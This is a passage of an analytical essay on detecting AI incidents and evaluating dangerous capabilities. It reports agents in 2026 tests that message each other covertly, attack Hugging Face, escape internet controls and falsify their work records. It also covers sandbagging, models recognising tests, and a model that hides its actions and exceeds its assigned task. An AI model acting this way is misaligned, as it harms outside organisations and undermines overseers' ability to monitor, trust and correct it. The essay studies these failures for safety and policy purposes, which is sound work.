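This time OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and told the software's maker about the flaw. But the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood what the message board meant, and the tests resumed on 7 July. A day later agents found a new way to exchange messages, and three days after that they attacked Hugging Face.

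The early July repair resembles the indicator light at Three Mile Island. The repair closed the particular routes the agents had used, but the company kept giving impossible tasks to very persistent agents. OpenAI later found that its own training had contributed. Some training runs had rewarded models after they used methods nobody intended, which had probably made the behaviour more common.

OpenAI calls the attack an outlier, the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination of circumstances in July may have been rare, but some of the behaviour behind it was becoming more common. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model involved.

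### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July another alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were now breaking into the company's own systems. These break-ins were not part of the attack on Hugging Face, but while investigating them, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked for them to be cancelled. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. By the end of 20 July OpenAI had concluded that the two cases were probably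 one, and it told the public the next day.

Hugging Face knew about the harm, but the records that showed its cause were at OpenAI, which did not know any harm had occurred. In the invented overdose example, the greatest losses came at the steps where someone has to connect the harm with the AI system and report it. Here, two expert companies that were both already investigating took nine days from the start of the attack to make that connection. It might have taken them much longer if the agents had stayed out of OpenAI's own systems.

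### The other incidents of 2026

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic disclosed its models' breaches on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that these breaches dated back to April and that the tests had been set up wrongly. Two more cases became known in September, one involving a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme, and the other a test of Google's Gemini.

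| Incident | Setting | Who noticed | Delay | Would product surveillance have covered it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Security test at OpenAI | Hugging Face noticed the attack; OpenAI noticed related activity | 9 days to attribution, 10 to public disclosure | No |
| Access to a Medicare portal, 18 June | Unclear | Unclear | 84 days until the government was told, on 10 September | Only if a customer was using the agent |
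| Breaches of three organisations, from April | Security tests at Anthropic | Unclear; Anthropic disclosed them | 3 to 4 months to disclosure for the earliest, on 30 July | No |
| Gemini incident, May | Test | Unclear | 3 to 5 months to confirmation, in September | No |

The delays are not strictly comparable, because a company may have known about an incident for weeks before it told anyone. Even so, only the Hugging Face attack became public in days instead of months, probably in part because the victim itself announced it.

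At least three of these incidents had no users for post-market surveillance to observe. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but the agents ran a version with reduced safeguards. A regulator who searched every customer conversation with the released version would have found nothing about the attack.

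OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, the company had weaker safeguards on the more dangerous version it was testing than on the version customers use. But OpenAI checked this after the attack, when it already knew what to look for, and it describes some of the experiments as preliminary.

The number of incidents is disputed. If California is right that OpenAI publicly reported only about a third of the cases in which it lost control of its agents, a risk estimate based on the public count would be too low by a factor of about three, even if somebody knew the exact probability that an incident becomes a catastrophe. The nuclear record suggests that the number of incidents matters less than how close the worst few came to disaster, which outsiders know even less about.

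### What the companies changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked the hacking test from running. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the attack, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. But on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family, so a full recall took nine days even inside the company that built the models.

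OpenAI also changed how staff respond to alarms. It now aims to notify them within 30 minutes when its monitors detect worrying behaviour in an agent's written reasoning or actions. If on-call teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A rule like this would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, since staff had already confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

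That claim has the same weakness as the one about commercial safeguards. Unlike a broken generator, an AI agent can also alter the records of its own work. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had researched ways to falsify these records because they wrongly believed the scoring system would read them. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. If agents learn to falsify records well, near misses will become harder to recognise just as they become more serious.

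The companies gave up the most by pausing training. Besides its two-week pause in August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted security tests with outside partners and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

A longer list of restrictions followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a control on internet access on 20 September and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents probed American government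 websites. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the cut-off from the internet, both described earlier, followed the pause.

### Who investigates

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues improved on a company's own account, but OpenAI set its limits. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company chose the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the warnings in May and OpenAI's handling of the incident, which would show why nobody acted sooner. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text.

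The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to review more than 1,000 very long records. They also acknowledge considering that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI was forthcoming and gave them more data when they asked.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for deeper investigations, in which independent researchers would establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. These could take weeks or months. Investigators with that remit in early July might have asked why the agents were looking for a way out, as well as which one they had found.

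The NRC's analysts can review incidents at nuclear plants without being invited. When the agency moved the precursor programme to a different office in 1998, its commissioners insisted that the work stay independent of the staff who license plants. No organisation is in a similar position to review AI incidents.

### Warnings heeded, or luck

Someone who trusts the present arrangements can point out that the companies acted on the warnings they received. OpenAI's monitors raised alarms in June and July. The company repaired the flaws it found, disclosed its responsibility a day after discovering it, and let outsiders read records that it could have kept private. Anthropic and Meta then came forward about their own tests. Both OpenAI and Anthropic gave up weeks of training in a very competitive industry. As far as anyone knows, the incidents killed or injured no one, and the companies learned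 what they should from a precursor.

A sceptic can see the same incident as a series of missed chances. OpenAI's staff saw the behaviour in May and let the test continue after the alarm in June. Hugging Face discovered the attack, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents only because those agents had meanwhile set off an alarm elsewhere. Axios quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

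The evidence supports the sceptic's view of detection and the companies' view of response. In June an alarm about agents moving through OpenAI's network did not stop any tests. In September a query to a chatbot led to a halt in the run that produced it, and within days nearly all work with the most capable models had stopped too. Such a large change in three months suggests that precursors can alter a developer's behaviour. But the September incident was another escape onto the internet, two months after OpenAI began strengthening its controls, so the company was responding faster but had not removed the cause.

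The change also happened only because an attack on another company succeeded. Hugging Face could recover, investigate and share findings with OpenAI. To prevent a catastrophe that began in the same way, a developer would have to respond as strongly to notes like those that agents left for one another in May, when nobody outside had been harmed.

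## What tests for dangerous capabilities can show before harm occurs

Testers can look for danger before even a near miss has occurred. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, they check whether a model can take, or help someone take, a step that a catastrophe would require. For example, someone who wants to release a pathogen must first produce it, so testers can check whether a model helps people with that kind of laboratory work.

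People who worry about catastrophe usually propose tests for dangerous capabilities as the substitute for trials and surveillance. The main advantage is that these tests need far fewer observations. A catastrophe might follow only one use in a trillion, partly because hardly anyone who uses the model wants to cause one. A tester who plays the attacker removes that source of rarity. If a model can explain a difficult procedure, it will probably do so most times a tester asks, so a few dozen questions may be enough to find out whether it can. The disadvantage is that the tester has to infer harm from the test result rather than measure it.

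### From a test score to a catastrophe

That argument has three steps, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Step | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores well, so it has the ability | Test tasks that resemble the real work, and reliable grading | The grader passes answers that would not work in practice |
| The model has the ability, so people who use it succeed more often | Experiments in which people attempt the real task with and without the model | People ask the wrong questions or can't spot wrong answers |
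| More people succeed, so a catastrophe is more likely | Estimates of how many people would try and what else would stop them | The number of attackers is unknown and may change |

Suppose that 50 people a year try to make a catastrophic weapon, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. An attempt would succeed about once every 200 years. If a model doubles each person's chance, the interval falls to 100 years. If it also makes the project look feasible enough that ten times as many people try, the interval falls to ten years. An experiment could measure the doubling, but not how many people try or how likely they are to succeed without the model.

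### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

Most published research on AI and biology covers only how models perform on written tests. Leading models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but a novice with good instructions may still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far of whether models help novices with laboratory work.

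Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks modelled on reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

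The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with all AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Neither group received a protocol, and participants had to choose their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

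Four people with the models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, making no difference, or multiplying it by about two and a half.

The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. If two more people in the group with models had succeeded, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise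 from 6.6% to 13.2%. Testing a necessary step instead of the catastrophe therefore makes an effect easier to detect only if a fair number of participants can complete the step.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been with more completions. They interpret the result to mean that the average benefit per task was modest and probably no more than 2.6-fold.

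Other results suggest that the models helped a little. People who had them grew cells successfully more often (69% against 55%) and about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher among people with models on 21 of them. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn such partial progress into success.

The models helped least with assembling DNA, where they frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Novices often could not spot these errors, though a specialist might have. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from video than from text. People who used the models more were not noticeably better at growing cells.

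The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require anyone to join the steps into one project. But the result could also be too reassuring about today's models. The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added in August, and developers have since released several generations of more capable ones. Better models could eliminate errors such as incorrect DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention a specialised biology system that already makes fewer such errors. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

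### How Anthropic judges its own models

An eight-week laboratory trial is too slow to repeat for every new model, so companies rely mainly on quicker evidence. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team needs to develop a new kind of weapon.

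In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities, as it did Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Sonnet 5.5 later.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports tests of the model's biological capabilities. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, compared with an average of 0.221 for experts. Another test asked it to design DNA that would pass a supplier's safety screening and still work, and it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test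 because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would function.

All of these results concern the first step of the argument, from score to ability. Anthropic judges in the document's summary that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 abilities, but concludes in the detailed section only that the model "may cross" the threshold. This uncertainty matters less because Anthropic applies the CB-1 safeguards either way. As a precaution, it also treats its newer models as a significant help to novices, although the only large trial found no clear effect. That trial was too small to show that the precaution is unnecessary.

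The CB-2 judgement depends much more on people's opinions. Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rate its help from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and nobody in either group gave it a 4. The specialists found scale errors of a factor of ten or more, and doses that turned out to be guesses. The model also tended to propose the same design however they asked.

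In another exercise, five teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The teams with a relevant specialist scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the exercise's organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. This seems uncomfortably close to what CB-2 describes. However, the teams only wrote plans, and because all of them had the model, the exercise can't show how well the generalists would have done without it.

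Readers can check whether the published scores support Anthropic's conclusion. They cannot verify the scores themselves without the scenarios and full conversations, which the company has good reason to keep private. Outside experts took part in the ratings and outside organisations helped build several of the tests, but Anthropic does not report any independent organisation's judgement on whether the model reaches CB-2.

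METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. After seeing non-public material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, a problem that someone reading only the report might have missed. METR later ran its own tests of Mythos 5.1, and its findings on AI research were consistent with Anthropic's. A similar check is feasible for biology, since the independent evaluator SecureBio has assessed several models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

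Anthropic also controls the wording of the thresholds. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that an earlier version of CB-2 referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic described the new wording as a clarification. It is debatable whether the new threshold is harder to meet, but outsiders need to know about such changes before comparing different models' results.

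### What it means when a model fails a test

A model that completes a dangerous task has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may have used it badly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower limit on what a model can do, but not an upper limit. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

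A test can greatly underestimate a model if the software supporting it is inadequate. In one test of hacking skill, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type. Another group then connected the same model to better supporting software, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

When a test doesn't find a dangerous ability, that can be good evidence that the model lacks it, if the test would probably have found it. Barnett and Thiergart are right, though, that no test can prove an ability is absent. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model can do something dangerous, and their test detects the ability four times out of five when it exists. If the test finds nothing, the chance drops to about 8%. With a test that detects the ability only one time in five, the chance drops only to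 26%. Evaluators could estimate how sensitive a test is by trying it on models they know have the ability.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing for deliberate misuse could work in principle, because evaluators only need to be better than attackers at getting results from the model. Developers have some advantages, since they can remove the model's training to refuse or train it further on the dangerous task. Anthropic did most of its weapons testing on a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores, though even that version occasionally refused. These advantages disappear if attackers obtain the model's parameters, because they can then use the same methods for as long as they like. Evaluators would also struggle to match a government with secret expertise.

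### Models that recognise a test

Human attackers may be less skilled than the evaluators, but an AI system that pursues its own aims could use abilities the evaluators never found. It might also fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported in late 2024 that some models deliberately did worse on tests of dangerous capabilities.

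A model has to recognise a test before it can behave differently in one. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model, from February 2026, could often tell tests from real use even when it didn't say so. Researchers who count how often a model says it is being tested will therefore underestimate how often it recognises a test. He agreed with Anthropic that the effect on the test results was still small, but expected later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less.

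Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in that reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. It considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic also monitored its internal use of the model and found no sandbagging, though such monitoring would be most likely to miss sandbagging that succeeded.

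Tests of what a model is inclined to do can mislead in either direction if the model suspects a test, because it could behave better than usual, or worse if it concludes that nobody will get hurt. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated security work in which Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether models would attack targets outside their assignment. GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack through the targets' software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off. The institute noted that awareness of the simulation might have affected the results. In some runs, Astra reasoned that an action was out of bounds but went ahead because it believed the action was harmless.

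### A mathematical model of the warning time

Developers' safety policies often assume that a model will show milder forms of a dangerous ability before the dangerous form appears. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the milder forms may give no warning if the developer tests too rarely, or if one advance produces both forms at once. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out how the chance of a warning depends on the quality of the tests.

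They place all dangers on a single scale and assume that evaluators report the highest level any test detects. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, r, which is higher where the tests are better. Tests can miss a danger but never raise a false alarm. Suppose a model's true level of danger has passed a threshold y* and reached y. If r is constant between the two, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

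e^(−r(y − y*))

This expression has the same form as e^(−np), the approximate chance that a trial of n uses shows no harm. But here the chance of a miss falls as the model becomes more dangerous, because more of the tests can detect the danger. Detection eventually becomes likely, but a catastrophe could happen first.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a danger scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold of 5. Detection rates of 2 for strong tests and 0.5 for weak ones reproduce their results. The table gives the chance that evaluators still have not noticed that danger has passed the threshold when it reaches 10.

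| Quality of testing above the threshold | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Under 0.01% | 8% |
| Falls sharply at level 6, to a rate of 0.1 | 9% | 41% |

Evaluators need good tests for dangers well above the threshold as well as just below it. If they have only the easier tests, for dangers below the threshold, they may not detect when it is crossed. But they can't track the approach to the threshold if they spend the whole budget testing for the most severe dangers, and they may then have no time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two. They also expect competition between companies to shorten testing, which would weaken tests for the most severe dangers more than other tests.

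These figures are not based on field data. Bova and colleagues found it hard to derive detection rates from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. They concede that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, because real tests produce false alarms and real dangers don't fit on one scale. Their work can help a developer decide where to add tests, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how likely a particular company is to miss a dangerous model. Sandbagging would be especially damaging because it could bring r close to zero for every test above a certain level, and adding more tests of the same kind would then achieve almost nothing.

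### A release that testing stopped

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own tests. The company had intended to offer the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool.

Nearly everything the public knows about why OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra comes from an interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes carried on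 without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe.

The model had also improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, the tendency to give up on hard tasks. Jain described a trade-off between an agent that persists through obstacles and one that stops at the limits of its instructions. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline while continuing to work on the underlying model.

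These press accounts give no test scores, number of test runs or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in one task in ten or one in 10,000, or how much worse it was than the model already on sale. The 29.2% attack rate is for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The escape onto the internet on 20 September involved a third model, as Mint notes.

The tests that stopped the release measured the model's behaviour rather than its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite its hacking ability, relying on safeguards and restricted access. Filters can block a customer's request for help with an attack, but they are less useful when an agent exceeds its instructions during an ordinary task.

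The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes cancel a planned product because of test results, before any customer is harmed. It is weaker evidence that the tests can find rare dangers, since faults that appeared in several kinds of internal test were probably fairly common. Because OpenAI never released the model, nobody can compare the test results with the harm the model would have caused.

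## The dispute over acting on hypothetical dangers

OpenAI could shelve its own product, GPT-6.1 Astra, without persuading anyone outside the company. A government that blocks a release imposes its decision on a company and its customers, some of whom will think the danger is imaginary. Officials can point to victims if the harm has already happened somewhere, but otherwise they have only test results and an argument about what harm might follow. Critics think that is usually too weak a basis for a ban.

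Narayanan and Kapoor make this case most fully in their two essays for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave institutions time to learn from mistakes. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, replied directly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within 2 to 10 years. It hopes people will get plenty of chances to learn from mistakes, but also wants to prepare for a world in which they get only one chance to handle the biggest risk.

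### What makes a risk speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Either it was on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled which. By contrast, an analyst who puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% mostly means that the outcome is not yet determined, and further observation is unlikely to change that.

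They apply the label mainly to catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes a disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user. They don't dismiss all catastrophic risks, and they call the risk of bioweapons real.

The AI Futures Project considers the distinction incoherent. Forecasts of nuclear war also rest on judgement. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and another quarter were above 40%. Unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could also decide whether a nuclear war happens. The group accepts that AI is the harder case but sees only a difference of degree. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously the risk that AI will erode social trust, although nobody has shown that this risk is above zero either.

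The distinction seems useful in a weaker form, because research can sometimes show that a feared mechanism does not exist. But the distinction gives no reason to ignore a speculative risk. Astronomers did not ignore YR4, and Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a goal in itself, by funding research on risks and monitoring how people use AI and how it fails. The AI Futures Project interprets them as telling policymakers to put speculative risks aside, though it concedes that they never explicitly recommend this.

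The AI Futures Project's best example of the danger of waiting for proof is Covid-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new virus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its spread in Wuhan. "Base-raters" replied that the world rarely changes so quickly, and that predicting a pandemic required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread equally well in other countries. The AI Futures Project argues that people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were certain of safety. It also mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. Two chosen examples can't show how often the people who worry are right, but Covid-19 does show that proof can arrive after the best time to act.

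### Whether anyone can give a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor separately object to probability estimates because they think a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, which car insurers have, or a precise model, which a poker player has. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. A speculative risk can still have a well-founded probability. The risk from the asteroid YR4 did, because astronomers can model orbits precisely.

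The effects of each policy are also uncertain, and it is sometimes unclear whether a policy would do more good than harm. A rule that restricts AI to a few companies might prevent one disaster and make another more likely. People also disagree about values, since some count extinction as the loss of all future generations and others do not.

Narayanan and Kapoor's deepest objection is that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who rejects the premises behind a 10% estimate of catastrophe has been given no reason to accept the restriction, however carefully the forecasters worked. The AI Futures Project replies that rules against AI bias, a harm Narayanan and Kapoor care about, might fail the same standard. The challenge is fair, although a regulator can at least point the public to cases of bias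 that have already occurred.

### Extraordinary intervention

In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan answer the writer Derek Thompson, who had suggested that AI might justify extraordinary government action. They propose judging how extraordinary an intervention is by three marks:

- It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of a harm that someone anticipates and nobody has demonstrated.
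- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal governance, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention with all three marks may still be right, but each mark means it needs stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists.

Kapoor and Narayanan rate voluntary evaluations before release as relatively low on this scale and think such tests could give defenders time to prepare. They mainly oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Enforcing nuclear nonproliferation has taken inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it had the advantage that a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would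 probably have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, then tighten the rules as training became cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who wants extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop.

They also point to past mistakes, such as the American government's attempts to restrict encryption. It put export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of online commerce. The case is good evidence that governments can underestimate the downsides of a restriction. Governments can reverse such mistakes, as they did here, but they do not always do so. Kapoor and Narayanan note that terrorism after the invention of dynamite led to an expansion of FBI surveillance that society accepted.

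### Resilience as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to build resilience, society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm from any source. They adopt Marchant and Stevens's list of four approaches to governing new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which operate before a product is in use, and liability and resilience, which operate mainly afterwards. Marchant and Stevens consider the first two poorly suited to AI because its risks are hard to establish before deployment.

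Resilience still requires preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor group the proposals they favour as follows.

| Kind of policy | Examples | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Whatever happens with AI |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research funding, transparency rules, technical expertise in government | Whatever happens with AI |
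| Direct preparation | Early warning, adverse event reporting, whistleblower protection, defences against known dangers | Whatever happens with AI |
| Spreading AI and control over it | Open model releases, competition, several regulators | If AI remains a normal technology |

The measures in the first three rows are attractive because people can support them without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. An early-warning system for disease, for example, is worth having even if no AI model ever helps anyone make a pathogen.

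Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the last row is different, because those policies might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government that changes course cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It would need a warning before the dangerous release, and the two sides disagree about whether one would come.

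Resilience also helps much less when a harm leaves little to recover. The AI Futures Project argues that if attackers and defenders both rely on misaligned AI systems, having more systems on the defenders' side may not help, because the systems might cooperate with one another.

### Whether a dangerous system would fail early

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a warning mainly because of how organisations adopt technology. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such power to a system that had not already proved reliable in less important work. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

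The AI Futures Project doubts that companies are so careful. Shortly before it wrote its reply, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent sexual threats after an apparently untested update. The company briefly took the chatbot down, then restored it. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals choosing software to detect sepsis, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that most of this use happened without their institutions' involvement.

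The Grok fault is strong evidence that companies do not always test first. But it was obvious within hours and could do only limited damage in that setting, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict for a crude failure. The events at OpenAI in 2026 fit their argument less well. Agents misbehaved in May and June, as the argument predicts, but staff let the test continue.

A deceptive system is a harder problem, because it would behave well in unimportant jobs and wait for more important ones. Suppose 1,000 AI systems go through five stages of increasing responsibility. Of the 1,000 systems, 100 are crudely misaligned, and each stage has a 50% chance of exposing any one of them. Another ten are deceptive, and each stage has only a 2% chance of exposing any one of them. After five stages, about three crudely misaligned systems and nine deceptive ones remain undetected.

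The stages have removed nearly 90% of the misaligned systems, but the share of misaligned systems that are deceptive has risen from one in 11 to about three in four. An organisation that judged the procedure by how many misaligned systems it caught would consider it a success, and would then give its most important work to a group in which most of the misaligned systems were deceptive.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this objection and accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", which developers should address during development and throughout use. Defenders can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and rely on several layers of protection, many of them outside the model. They also expect people to keep control of important decisions.

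This answer replaces the claim that ordinary adoption would expose a dangerous system with the claim that developers will build methods good enough to expose it. They may well do so, but engineers usually improve a method by studying its failures, and they wouldn't know about the cases where a system successfully deceived them. Researchers can partly get round this by training a model to hide a known flaw and checking whether another team finds it. This tests how well the team detects planted deception, which may be easier to find than deception that arises by itself.

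The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and outside controls are valuable while AI systems are near human ability, but it expects these measures to fail against much more capable systems. It compares the problem to espionage, since good passwords stop ordinary criminals but an intelligence service also needs to know that its own agents are loyal. The disagreement about deception therefore depends heavily on how capable AI systems will become and how soon.

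### Dangers nobody has imagined

Both sides face what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell think the uncertainty about AI may be worse, because nobody can list all the possible events. They call this deep ambiguity. Capable models may create new routes to harm, yet people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

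Tests cannot fully solve this problem, because testers mostly examine what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that banks and regulators use to check whether a financial institution would survive a crisis. The stress tests used before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, so an institution could pass them and still be exposed to the crisis.

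Carpenter and Ezell also argue that a regulator cannot justify the most restrictive policy merely by imagining an apocalypse that it would prevent. They say anyone who imagines such a disaster should also consider humanity's likely best response to it.

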